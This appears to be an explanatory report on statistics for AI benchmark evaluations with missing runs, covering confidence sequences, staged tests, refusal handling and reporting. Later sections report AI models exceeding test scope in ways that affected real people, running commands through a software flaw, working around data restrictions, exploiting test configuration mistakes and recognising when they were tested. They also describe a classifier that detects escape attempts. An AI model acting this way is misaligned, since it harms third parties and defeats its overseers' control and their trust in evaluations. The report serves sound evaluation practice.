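Some evaluators want to watch the score after every task and stop whenever they like. For this they need a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals recalculated as the data come in. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it by the chance that any interval in the series is ever wrong. The difference from an ordinary 95% interval is where the "every" goes:

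> ordinary interval: for every sample size *n* chosen in advance, the chance that the interval at *n* contains the true rate is at least 95%
>
> confidence sequence: the chance that the intervals at every *n* all contain the true rate is at least 95%

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is wrong 5% of the time at each sample size. These errors don't always occur in the same evaluations, so the chance that the interval is wrong at some point as the sample grows is higher than 5%. An evaluator who stops when the interval looks decisive is also more likely to stop when it is wrong. A confidence sequence stays valid because its error rate applies to all the possible stopping points together.

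An evaluator can construct a confidence sequence by imagining a gambler. To test whether the agent solves more than half of similar tasks, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets 20% of their current wealth on the agent succeeding at each task, at even odds. Each success multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2, and each failure multiplies it by 0.8. If the agent's true success rate is half or less, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check after every task and announce "more than half" as soon as the wealth reaches 20. To get an interval, the evaluator sets up such a game against every possible success rate and keeps the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached 20.

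With 96 successes and 64 failures, the wealth is 1.2⁹⁶ × 0.8⁶⁴, or about 25, so the claim passes, but it would have failed with 95 successes and 65 failures.

| Method | Successes needed out of 160 | Successes needed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A single test at that point | 91 | 113 |
| Two planned looks | 92 | 114 |
| A look after every task, betting 20% | 96 | 118 |

The evaluator has to choose the stake before the run, and 20% happens to be the best one for an agent that solves 60%. A stake of 10% would have left a wealth of only 11. To avoid relying on one guess, Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, divide the money among five gamblers who bet between 3% and 50%. In this game the gamblers' average wealth would be about 8.5, so the evaluator would have to keep going. Being free to stop at any time can therefore mean a longer run, and an evaluator who needs to check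 the results only once or twice should plan those checks instead.

### What these methods don't repair

These methods control the errors that come from looking at the results repeatedly. They assume that the tasks seen so far are a fair sample of the rest, so they don't correct for informative missingness.

The agent in the earlier example solves 57.5% of the tasks that finish and 20% of those that time out, for an overall rate of exactly half. With the stricter bars of 92 and 114, the evaluator would still wrongly announce "more than half" 53% of the time. The gambler's rule is harder to satisfy, but it would still produce a false announcement at least 29% of the time, because the bets cover only tasks that return a score.

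Checking results as they arrive can create the same problem even if every run eventually finishes. Quick runs come back first, and the agent may do better on those, so an early interval describes the quick tasks. The evaluator can prevent this by putting the tasks in random order beforehand and counting scores in that order. If task 31 is still running, the score for task 32 isn't counted until task 31 finishes. Random order also helps if the money runs out after 160 tasks, because the other 40 are then missing completely at random and the planned looks still apply.

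If the missing runs may be informative, an evaluator can count each one as a failure in a test of "more than half". The guarantee then holds whatever caused the runs to go missing, but the agent in the running example would have 96 successes out of 200, far below any of the thresholds.

### What half a benchmark can establish

Khosravi and Huo apply the betting idea to leaderboards, where people often check the ranking while an evaluation is still running. In a simulation, six equally accurate models answered 2,000 questions while someone checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods designed for a single check produced at least one false statement in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test, compared with 1.6% for the new method. With only one check, at a point chosen in advance, the standard methods erred in about 3.5% of runs, so the repeated checking caused the excess errors.

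For each ordered pair of models, the method has a gambler bet that the first will outscore the second. It also lists every possible ranking, including those with ties. If a ranking were true, certain gamblers would be making losing bets, so the method removes that ranking when their average wealth reaches 20. It certifies that model A is better than model B once every remaining ranking places A above B. Three models have 13 possible rankings and eight have 545,835, so larger leaderboards need shortcuts, one of which may certify fewer pairs.

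Khosravi and Huo tested this method on published results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The twenty highest-scoring models form 190 pairs. Halfway through the questions, the method had certified on average half of the true orderings within these pairs. The certified orderings apply to the models' scores on all of MMLU, including the remaining questions.

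| Benchmark | Orderings certified halfway, top 20 models | Orderings certified halfway, all 395 models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | 49% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 22% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | 17% | 55% |
| WinoGrande | 2% | 26% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0% | 48% |

This method lets an evaluator narrow a claim after seeing the results without raising the false positive rate. An evaluator who has to stop halfway through MMLU can give up the full ranking and publish only the orderings the method has certified. Those orderings depend on the data, but the 5% error limit still holds because it covers every ordering the method could have certified. Only one of 900 runs on real data contained a wrong statement.

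How many orderings the method can certify halfway through depends heavily on the benchmark. MMLU and HellaSwag each have more than 10,000 questions and the other four benchmarks have fewer than 1,400, which probably explains most of the difference. Halfway through an agent evaluation with 200 tasks, the method would certify very little unless the systems' scores were far apart. The top twenty models are also hard to order because their scores are close. Among twenty models spread across the leaderboard, the method certified 91% of the orderings halfway through MMLU.

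The method requires the evaluator to fix a random order of questions beforehand and to have a score on every question for each model still in the evaluation. A partial failure can easily break either requirement. For example, a model that times out on hard questions will be missing scores for them.

An evaluator may, however, deliberately stop evaluating a model once it is clearly outside the top three, if that was the only question about it. The missing results don't invalidate the decision, because it depends only on recorded scores. Deciding whether each of the 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the runs that a full MMLU evaluation would need.

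### How much early stopping saves

Two papers from July 2026 examine how many runs evaluators can save by stopping early. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) use a group-sequential design with Pocock's approach. They start with 600 examples, add 100 at a time, and test after each batch until the results meet a stopping rule chosen by the user. They tried this on recorded results for 206 models that handle both images and text.

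| Aim | Rule for stopping | Examples saved |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate one model's score | The interval is within 2.5 points either way | 80% |
| Estimate it as precisely as is worthwhile | More examples barely narrow the interval | 44% |
| Find the better of two models more than 2 points apart | The difference is significant | Usually at least 60% |
| Decide whether a new model beats the current one by 2 points | It clearly does, or is unlikely to | 37% |
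| Filter out models that score below 60 | The score is below 60, or known to within 2 points | 70% |

The savings mostly disappear when models have similar scores. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full benchmark, and many of the gaps between leading models are smaller than that. Arviv and colleagues found that their method could tell apart 76% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. But their method could use all 14,400 examples in the benchmark, so the difference is partly due to the extra data.

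The ranking does not correct for comparing many pairs. Five models form ten pairs, and if ten independent comparisons each had a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be up to 40%. The real figure would be lower because the pairs share models, but a ranking with a proper guarantee would still need more examples, so the savings would be smaller than reported.

Hsu and Shekhar instead choose which question to ask next. Their method uses earlier models' records to predict the new model's chance on each question, then picks questions that should narrow the confidence sequence fastest. To keep the estimate fair, it adjusts for how likely it was to pick each question:

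> estimate = average prediction + (result − prediction for this question) / (*N* × *q*)

*N* is the number of questions and *q* is the probability of picking this one. If there are 200 questions and the method is four times as likely to pick one of them as a random draw would be, a surprising answer to that question moves the estimate only a quarter as far. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, but the intervals will narrow more slowly.

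The benefit of choosing questions this way is uncertain. In experiments on several synthetic datasets, picking questions at random sometimes did better than the more elaborate rules. Bad predictions slow the method down. Concentrating on a few questions also slows it down, because a question with a very small *q* can move the estimate a long way, so the gambler has to bet cautiously.

Hsu and Shekhar can make this adjustment because their method sets *q*, so they know it exactly. Correcting for timeouts in the same way would mean giving more weight to tasks that were unlikely to finish, but nobody knows the probability that a run will time out. Estimating it from recorded features of the task brings back the assumption that those features explain the missing results.

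### Narrowing between two stages

Clinical trials also have a method for changing the claim partway through. A trial might begin with all patients and continue with only those who have a particular genetic marker. Similarly, an evaluator could test an agent on all kinds of tasks, see that it does best on one subset, and run new tasks from that subset only. The final test can use data from both stages if the evaluator fixed the method in advance.

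Simply pooling the successes would be wrong, because the first stage decided what went into the second. The *inverse-normal method* instead turns each stage's p-value into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above zero that a normal variable would exceed with that probability. It then adds the two with fixed weights:

> *z* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂, where *w*₁² + *w*₂² = 1

If the claim is false and the second stage uses new tasks, the second stage's z-score has a standard normal distribution regardless of the first stage's results. The weighted sum of the two z-scores then has the same distribution, even if the evaluator used the first stage's results to choose the number or kind of tasks in the second.

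Evaluators have to fix the weights before the first stage. If they could pick the weights after seeing both results, they would favour whichever stage looked better, and the false positive rate for a single claim could reach 11.5%.

The combined test does not correct for picking the best-looking subset. If an agent's true success rate is no more than half on each of two separate groups of tasks, and the evaluator continues with the group that looks better, the test gives a false positive about 9% of the time. *Closed testing* brings this back to 5%. Under this method, the evaluator accepts the claim about the chosen subset only if a test rejects each combination of false claims that includes it.

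With one subset, the evaluator has to reject two hypotheses before claiming that the agent solves more than half of the subset. The subset hypothesis is that the agent solves no more than half of the subset. The joint hypothesis is that it solves no more than half of the subset and no more than half of all tasks. If the subset claim is false, one of these two hypotheses matches the truth. To make the claim anyway, the evaluator would have to wrongly reject that hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

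Suppose the first stage gives p = 0.20 for all tasks and 0.03 for the subset. A simple p-value for the joint hypothesis is the Bonferroni value, which is the smaller p-value multiplied by the number of claims, or 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. In the second stage, the evaluator runs new tasks from the subset and gets p = 0.02. This serves for both hypotheses because there are no new data on the other tasks. With equal weights, the joint test is:

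> *z* = (1.55 + 2.05) / √2 = 2.55, so p ≈ 0.005

For the subset hypothesis, 1.88 replaces 1.55, and the combined p-value is about 0.003. Both combined p-values are below 0.05, so the claim passes. The table also shows two other possible results for the second stage.

| p-value from the new tasks | Combined, joint hypothesis | Combined, subset hypothesis | Both stages | New tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
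| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.003 | Passes | Passes |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.04 | Fails | Fails |

In the last row, the claim would have passed a test of the subset hypothesis alone. It fails the joint test because part of the evidence comes from noticing the subset when its results happened to look good.

Using both stages makes the claim easier to establish here, because the p-value on the new tasks only has to be 0.22 or less, compared with 0.05 or less if the evaluator ignores the first stage. An agent with a 60% chance of passing on the new tasks alone would have about an 87% chance with both stages.

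But given these first-stage results, an agent that solves only half of the subset would also pass 22% of the time. The 5% guarantee is an average over all possible first-stage results, most of which would be less encouraging than these. A reader who distrusts the first stage, perhaps because so many of its runs failed, has good reason to rely only on the new tasks.

Old data can also count against a claim. If the joint p-value from the first stage is above about 0.25, the combined test is harder to pass than a test on the new tasks alone. Considering more candidate subsets also makes the combined test harder to pass, because it raises the joint p-value. If the evaluator had looked at five subsets as well as the full set, the joint p-value would be 6 × 0.03 = 0.18, and the new tasks would need a p-value of about 0.08 or less.

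After a partial failure, the p-value for all tasks may be far too low because the hardest tasks are missing. That doesn't affect the Bonferroni value in this example, which depends only on the subset's p-value of 0.03 and would still be 0.06 if the evaluator counted every missing run as a failure. The subset's own results need to be complete, or missing only by chance.

An evaluator who did not plan the combined test before the first run should use the new tasks alone, as in the declaration. Suppose the new tasks give p = 0.25. With equal weights, the joint p-value is 0.057 and the claim fails. Giving the first stage four times as much weight (in terms of *w*²) lowers it to 0.045 and the claim passes. An evaluator who already knew the first-stage results could easily find a reason to choose those weights.

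### What drug regulators require

The International Council for Harmonisation has a draft guideline on adaptive clinical trials, dated June 2025, which the FDA published as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). It does not appear to be final, because the FDA lists it as a draft that is "Not for implementation".

The draft covers only changes that researchers planned before the trial. It doesn't cover changes proposed after an unexpected interim result, which are the kind most evaluators would be making after a partial failure. It doesn't recommend particular formulas, but for changes of sample size it favours methods that fix the weight of each stage in advance. These methods control the false positive rate even if the researchers depart from their planned rule, for example because of a safety problem. According to the draft, the false positive rate can more than double if researchers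 change the sample size based on the interim effect and then use an ordinary test.

A plan that allows the sample size to change has to state and justify the smallest and largest possible samples, the expected rule for choosing the size, and the final analysis. The draft also asks researchers to judge which effects would be large enough to matter, because a bigger sample can make a smaller effect statistically significant. Likewise, if an evaluator extends a run from 200 tasks to 2,000, an agent that solves 52% could then pass a test of whether it solves more than half, and that result may be of little use.

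To narrow the population, researchers have to specify in advance the candidate groups, how they will choose among them, and how they will analyse the result. They need a scientific reason for the narrowing, such as evidence from earlier trials that the treatment works better in one group. If they divide patients by a measurement rather than a yes-or-no characteristic, they have to justify the cutoff. In the running example, they would have to decide before the first run that "short" means under 50,000 tokens and explain why the agent might do better below that length.

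The draft also sets strict conditions for keeping the original, wider claim. If a trial continues with all patients, the plan must set criteria for the group expected to benefit less, including a minimum effect size. Good results in the other group are not enough. By that standard, an evaluator could not claim success on all tasks from a high score on the short ones and a few completed long runs.

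Controlling the false positive rate does not make the score accurate. According to the draft, researchers tend to select groups with favourable interim results, so an ordinary final estimate may be too high, and adjusted estimates that reduce this bias are preferable. More simply, an evaluator can use both stages to test the claim but only the new tasks to calculate the score.

Drug companies praised the draft ICH E20 guideline overall, but they objected to having to justify their choice of an adaptive design because it seemed to take more effort than justifying an ordinary trial (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*).

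The rules on secrecy need some changes for AI. In a clinical trial, an independent committee reviews the interim results because patients and doctors who hear about them may behave differently. Poor scores on the first 160 tasks won't change how an agent behaves, but the people running it might improve the prompts or the harness before the second stage. The evaluator could have a colleague calculate the interim scores and pass on only the decision about which tasks to run next. Anyone who knows the rule can still infer from that decision that the agent did better on the remaining tasks. The draft therefore also recommends comparing the results of the two stages at the end. If the agent solved 72% of the short tasks in the first stage and 90% in the second, the evaluator should find out what changed before combining them.

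## Making the choice and reporting it

Combining results from two stages takes a plan made before the first run, and most evaluators who face a partial failure won't have one. They can still limit how much the score influences them by working through five questions in this order:

1. Does the conclusion hold at both worst-case bounds? If it does, the evaluator can report it and leave the missing runs alone.
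2. Did the model or the equipment cause the failures? The model's failures count in the score, and only the equipment's failures are missing data.
3. Can the evaluator restore the conditions of the first run? If not, a rerun will measure something else.
4. Can the evaluator describe a narrower boundary without mentioning any result? If so, the claim can shrink to fit it.
5. What would a rerun cost, and what would a wrong claim cost?

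The bounds come first because if they settle the verdict, the missing runs couldn't have changed it. Skipping those runs therefore can't bias the verdict or change the false positive rate.

The evaluator could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the scores to answer the questions about cause, conditions and boundary, using the plan, the error messages and the logs of the unfinished runs. The colleague won't know which option would save the claim, so they can't favour it. The question about cost comes last because it is the easiest to use as an excuse, and an evaluator who likes the first score will tend to find a rerun too expensive.

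In the running example, the bounds of 48% and 68% are on either side of 50%, so the evaluator has to find out what stopped the 40 runs.

### The running example under four causes

| Cause of the 40 missing runs | What the evaluator does | Score | Does the agent solve more than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage, tasks in random order | Retries the 40 (the agent solves 12) | 108/200 = 54% | Yes on these 200, but not shown for similar tasks |
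| One-hour limit on long tasks | Counts them as failures | 96/200 = 48% | Not within an hour |
| Tests broken for every system | Removes them for every system | 96/160 = 60% | Yes, on tasks with working tests |
| Refusals, which the plan counts as failures | Counts them as failures and reports them separately | 96/200 = 48% | No |

Suppose the evaluator ran the tasks in random order and the provider went down for the last 40. The outage had nothing to do with the agent, so the evaluator should retry those 40 with the same settings. If the agent solves 12 of them, its overall score is 54%, with a confidence interval of about 47% to 61%. The claim that the agent can solve more than half of similar tasks looked safe when the score was 60%, but it is no longer secure, because an agent that solves exactly half of such tasks would score at least 54% about 14% of the time.

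Twelve is also suspiciously low. At its earlier rate the agent would have solved about 24 of the 40, and chance would produce a gap this large between two random groups of tasks only about once in a thousand times. The evaluator should check whether something changed at the provider, but shouldn't discard the 12 successes just because they are disappointing. Rerunning 40 of the completed tasks would be enough, since chance alone would rarely move their score by more than about 14 percentage points, and a fall of 30 would stand out. If the score falls that far, the old and new results can't be combined, and the evaluator has to repeat all 200 tasks.

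If the provider never comes back online, the evaluator can report the 60% as an estimate for all 200, because the other results are missing completely at random. The outage ruled out the rerun, so the evaluator made no choice that the score could have influenced.

Suppose the 40 runs were long tasks that reached a one-hour limit. If the plan set that limit as part of the test, the agent failed them, and the claim of "more than half" is false for these tasks. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent could do in four hours must declare that a new condition and report its score next to the 48%. Retrying only the timeouts would favour the agent, as explained earlier. If the agent can't see how much time it has left, rerunning all 100 long tasks, including the 60 that finished, is enough.

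If the tests crash no matter what an agent submits, they will crash again in a rerun. If the evaluator saved the agent's work and can repair the tests, scoring that work again takes little compute and restores all 200 tasks. Otherwise, the evaluator removes the 40 affected tasks for every system and recalculates any published score that included them. The evaluator also needs to check the tests for the other 160 tasks, because some may pass incorrect work.

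Refusals are the model's own behaviour, so how they count depends on the plan. If the plan counts them as failures, the evaluator should report that the agent solved 96 tasks, failed 64 and refused 40. If the plan doesn't cover refusals, the evaluator should give the score with and without refusals counted as failures, and base the verdict on the score less favourable to the claim.

A real partial failure often has several causes, as in the *AusClinBench* test of clinical policy. Suppose that 10 of the 40 tasks have broken tests, 15 are timeouts or refusals that count as failures, and a host error stopped the other 15. Removing the 10 tasks with broken tests leaves 190. The agent solved 96 of these and might have solved up to 111, so its score lies between 50.5% and 58.4%. The claim holds at both bounds for these 190 tasks, so the evaluator can make it without a rerun. But this result depends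 on removing the 10 tasks, because the lower bound is 48% if they stay in. The decision to remove them should therefore go to a colleague who doesn't know the scores.

### Refusals in practice

Evaluators faced this choice on a large scale with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Its safety classifiers screened prompts for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, evaluators who used Anthropic's API could count a refusal as a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Vals AI published scores for both options, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) does the same for that later model.

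| Model and benchmark | Another model answers refused prompts | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

Fable 5 ranked second or 94th on GPQA Diamond, depending on the choice. Both scores are correct. A customer who turns on the fallback gets roughly the higher score, and a customer who doesn't gets the lower one. Neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows. The choice hardly affected the overall index, so an evaluator who reported only the index would have unintentionally hidden the problem. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists the four benchmarks that the fallback mainly affected, including GPQA and Terminal-Bench.

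Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, left refused tasks out of its comparison. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Fable 5 refused another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished. If those refusals counted as zero, Opus 4.8 would lead as long as it averaged more than about 32 points on the 26 tasks, far below its average of 92 on the others. Tessl disclosed the exclusion and discussed it at length, but a reader who saw only the two averages would probably rank the models in the wrong order for everyday use.

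Evaluators have to prepare for this before the run. The UK AI Security Institute warns that if Inspect scores a refusal as zero, the result is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Inspect has a setting that turns refusals into errors and records the policy area that triggered each one, if known. Evaluators who use this setting but planned to count refusals as failures then have to add those tasks back into the denominator. When evaluators use a fallback model, Anthropic's interface does not report which policy area caused the first model to decline.

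### Whether a rerun is worth its cost

The cost of a rerun varies widely. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 cost $8.23 per task on CursorBench, a coding test, and $20,700 for one run of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Fable 5.1 cost $1,481 for five tasks on Vals AI's test of autonomous AI research. Retrying 40 tasks would cost about $330 at CursorBench's price and about $12,000 at the research test's price.

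To decide whether a rerun is worth the money, the evaluator needs a rough probability that the claim is wrong. If every success rate on the missing tasks is equally plausible, there is a 12% chance that the agent solves no more than half of the 200 tasks. At that probability, the $12,000 rerun is worthwhile if acting on a false claim would cost more than about $100,000, and the $330 rerun is worthwhile above about $2,700. Under the earlier pessimistic assumption that the missing tasks are harder, the chance rises to 60% and the threshold for the $12,000 rerun falls to about $20,000. These thresholds assume that the evaluator would otherwise publish the claim and that the rerun would settle it.

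The evaluator pays for the rerun, but a wrong claim usually harms someone else, so evaluators are likely to rerun too little. A team that wants to rely on the result could offer to pay for the missing runs.

### When the original conditions are gone

Sometimes a rerun is impossible. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 days after making them public, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them. Anyone halfway through evaluating either model lost access to it.

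Fable 5 later returned under the same name with additional safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two releases on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark with two categories. The score for connecting software systems fell from 61.33% to 59.33%, and the score for diagnosing faults fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. If the two categories count equally, an evaluator who had finished the first before the suspension and ran the second afterwards would have reported about 56%, nearly 10 points below the original model's score of about 65.5%. On another Mercor benchmark the two releases scored almost the same, at 43.6% and 43.3%. An evaluator could not have known in advance which benchmarks were safe to complete with the new release.

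Evaluators can also decline access if they find the terms unacceptable. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. ARC Prize would not submit its private test puzzles under those terms, so it did not run its verified tests on the model.

Test conditions may also become unavailable for safety reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, and UK AISI no longer provides internet access by default.

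Anthropic then found problems in its own testing. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents.

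Suppose our evaluator's 40 missing tasks needed live websites and this policy now applies. Running them offline would mostly show that an agent can't look things up without a connection, so adding those results to the 160 would lower the score for no good reason. It would be better to narrow the claim to tasks that don't need the internet, which is a feature boundary, or to build copies of the websites, declare this as a new condition and rerun every task that uses them. Neither option gives the score the agent would have had on the live internet, and the evaluator should report that score as unknown.

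New controls can change the test even when the tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for agents trying to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found configuration mistakes in its test environments that models had used. If such a mistake is fixed before a rerun, an agent that relied on it to complete a task may now fail, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

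### Making no claim

If the bounds leave the question open, the cause is unclear, and neither a rerun nor a neutral boundary is available, the evaluator can withhold the conclusion. ARC Prize did this with its high-effort results for o3 and o4-mini. Withholding the conclusion is also the right choice when runs finish but their scores don't measure what they should.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other signs of misalignment, met this second problem with Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's system card for that model (February 2026), Apollo says it received one early version on 24 January and another two days later. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently when it is not being tested. Apollo expected that designing experiments to get around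 this problem would take significant time, and it gave no formal assessment. It added that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

More runs of the same tests wouldn't have helped support a claim about behaviour outside tests. For that claim, every run was in effect missing, so the bounds would have stretched from 0% to 100%.

UK AISI tested an early version of the same model over three working days and chose to narrow its claim. It found no sabotage of safety research "on our task suite" and said it had tested only a limited number of sabotage scenarios. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, so UK AISI had less reason than Apollo to set its results aside. But when shown two conversations, the model could pick out the evaluation 80% of the time, and UK AISI warned that this ability might have affected the results. The narrow claim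 is useful as long as people who cite it keep the qualifier "on our task suite".

Withholding a conclusion has a drawback when a decision can't wait. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, objects that the system card treated Apollo's result as a procedural footnote when it should have been an alarm. The post also criticises how Anthropic judged a separate question, the model's capacity for autonomous research, on which the formal tests no longer gave clear answers. It says the judgement rested mainly on impressions and an internal survey of 16 people. When a test is inconclusive, decision-makers will use whatever evidence is left, and that evidence may be worse than an incomplete evaluation.

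Withholding a verdict can also favour whatever was going to happen anyway. If a company plans to release a model unless someone finds a problem, "no formal assessment" has the same practical effect as a pass, whereas it works as a fail if the company needs a positive finding before release. An evaluator can't control which rule the company uses, but can ask before testing starts. The evaluator can also state in the report that the safety question remains open, and it would help to say which experiment could answer it and how long that would take.

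After an ordinary partial failure, the evaluator can usually still give a decision-maker a range, such as "The agent solves between 48% and 68% of these tasks." That statement is true whatever caused the missing runs. The decision-maker can then act on the more dangerous end of the range, which may be the upper one.

### Capability claims and safety claims

Counting missing runs as failures is cautious if the claim is that an agent is good at something. A team choosing a coding agent would rather underestimate it than rely on it for work it can't do. The same rule can be reckless if the claim is that an agent is not capable enough to be dangerous.

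Suppose the 200 tasks are steps in cyberattacks, and the developer wants to claim that the agent solves fewer than half of them. The score is 48% if the 40 missing runs are counted as failures, so the claim holds, but it rises to 68% if they are all counted as successes, and the claim fails. It is more cautious to count missing runs against the claim, which here means counting them as successes.

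This makes safety claims very sensitive to missing data. If the agent solved none of 160 completed tasks, the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate for tasks like those would be about 1.9%. But it could still have solved all 40 missing tasks, or 20% of the target set. A developer can show that the agent solves fewer than 5% of the 200 tasks, whatever happened in the missing runs, only if the successes and missing runs total fewer than ten. A developer making this kind of claim should plan to complete nearly every run, and should be more willing to pay for a rerun than someone comparing coding agents.

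Refusals cause the same confusion. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because its classifiers detect these tasks and hand them to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits. Fable 5's score is good evidence of what its users can do while the classifiers work, but it badly understates what the model could do if someone got past them.

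When a model refuses test tasks, the obvious remedy is to test a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the released model refused influence-campaign tasks, so Anthropic judged its capability on a version trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards. An outside evaluator may not have access to such a version. The refused tasks then count as failures if the claim is about the released product, but as missing data if it is about the underlying model.

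For tests of behaviour, the evaluator has to ask which outcome would be bad. In UK AISI's cyber test, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If 50 runs had been planned and seven had crashed, the rate would have been 18% with the crashed runs counted as harmless and 32% with them counted as harmful. Runs that Anthropic's new classifier cuts short end without a normal score because the agent did something alarming, so an evaluator who excluded them as incomplete would remove the behaviour that a safety test is meant to detect.

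Assuming the worst about every missing run can be too pessimistic. If a power cut stopped seven runs in their first second, few people would believe that the agent would have attacked someone in all seven. The evaluator can use the logs to argue for a narrower range. But in a safety claim, the burden of proof is on whoever argues that the missing runs were harmless, and the report should still give the worst case.

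### What the report should state

A reader needs enough information to redo the calculation under a different choice. For the version of the running example with a provider outage, the record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned | 200 tasks, one run each, in random order |
| Attempted | 200, then 40 retries |
| Completed | 160 in the first run, 40 in the retries |
| Scored | 160 in the first run, 40 in the retries |
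| Causes | A host outage stopped tasks 161 to 200. There were no refusals or timeouts. |
| Choice | Retry all 40 with identical settings |
| When made | 4 December 2026, after the outage and before any retry |
| Already seen | The 60% score on the first 160 tasks |
| Result with the retries | 108/200 = 54% (interval 47% to 61%) |
| Result without them | 96/160 = 60% (interval 52% to 68%) |
| First-run bounds | 48% to 68% |
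| Unexplained | The agent solved 30% of the retried tasks and 60% of the others. |

Separate counts of planned, attempted, completed and scored runs show the stage at which an evaluation fell short. If the evaluator attempted fewer runs than planned, they probably ran out of money, time or access. If some attempted runs didn't complete, something stopped the agent. If some completed runs have no score, the scoring failed, and the evaluator may be able to fix it without rerunning the agent.

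The evaluator has to disclose in the report that they had seen the 60% before deciding to retry. Writing a rule for retries before the first run would have been better, but the disclosure still lets readers judge the risk of bias, which is small here because the retries lowered the score.

Vals AI's note on Fable 5.1 is short but gives readers enough to recompute the score another way. It reports the Terminal-Bench score with fallback answers (85.02%), the score with those tasks counted as failures (79.03%), and the number affected, 23 of 267. From these, readers can work out that there were 227 successes, 16 of which involved a fallback model. Leaving the 23 out would have given 211/244, or 86.5%, the highest of the three figures. Vals AI calls the 267 "tasks", but Terminal-Bench 2.0 had only 89, so they are probably three runs of each task. It would help if evaluators always stated whether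 they were counting tasks or runs.

### Signs of an undeclared choice

When a report leaves these things out, a reader can sometimes detect a hidden choice from the score. With one pass-or-fail run on each of 200 tasks, the score must be a multiple of 0.5 percentage points. A score of 61.3% is therefore impossible with 200 tasks, but it could come from 98 successes in 160. This check fails in many cases, including the running example, where 96 out of 160 gives the same 60% as 120 out of 200.

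Comparing systems often reveals more. If two systems' scores have different denominators, someone has dropped tasks for at least one of them. If a developer's own model had three attempts at each task and its competitor had one, the developer may have added attempts after a disappointing score. It is also worth asking why a category in the developer's last report is missing from the new one.

The wording of a boundary can also reveal that it was based on the results. "Completed tasks" and "valid runs" are outcome boundaries unless the report explains what made the others invalid. A cutoff such as "tasks under 47,000 tokens" looks adjusted to fit the results, especially if an earlier plan used 50,000.

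A report with no failures can also be suspicious. Several hundred agent runs without an error would be unusual, and the evaluator may have retried each failed run until it worked.

All of these signs have innocent explanations, so a reader who notices one should ask for the dated plan and the identifiers of every task without a first-run score. An evaluator who kept proper records can supply both without revealing the tasks. The reader can then calculate the bounds from the number of missing tasks and use the identifiers to check how other systems did on them.
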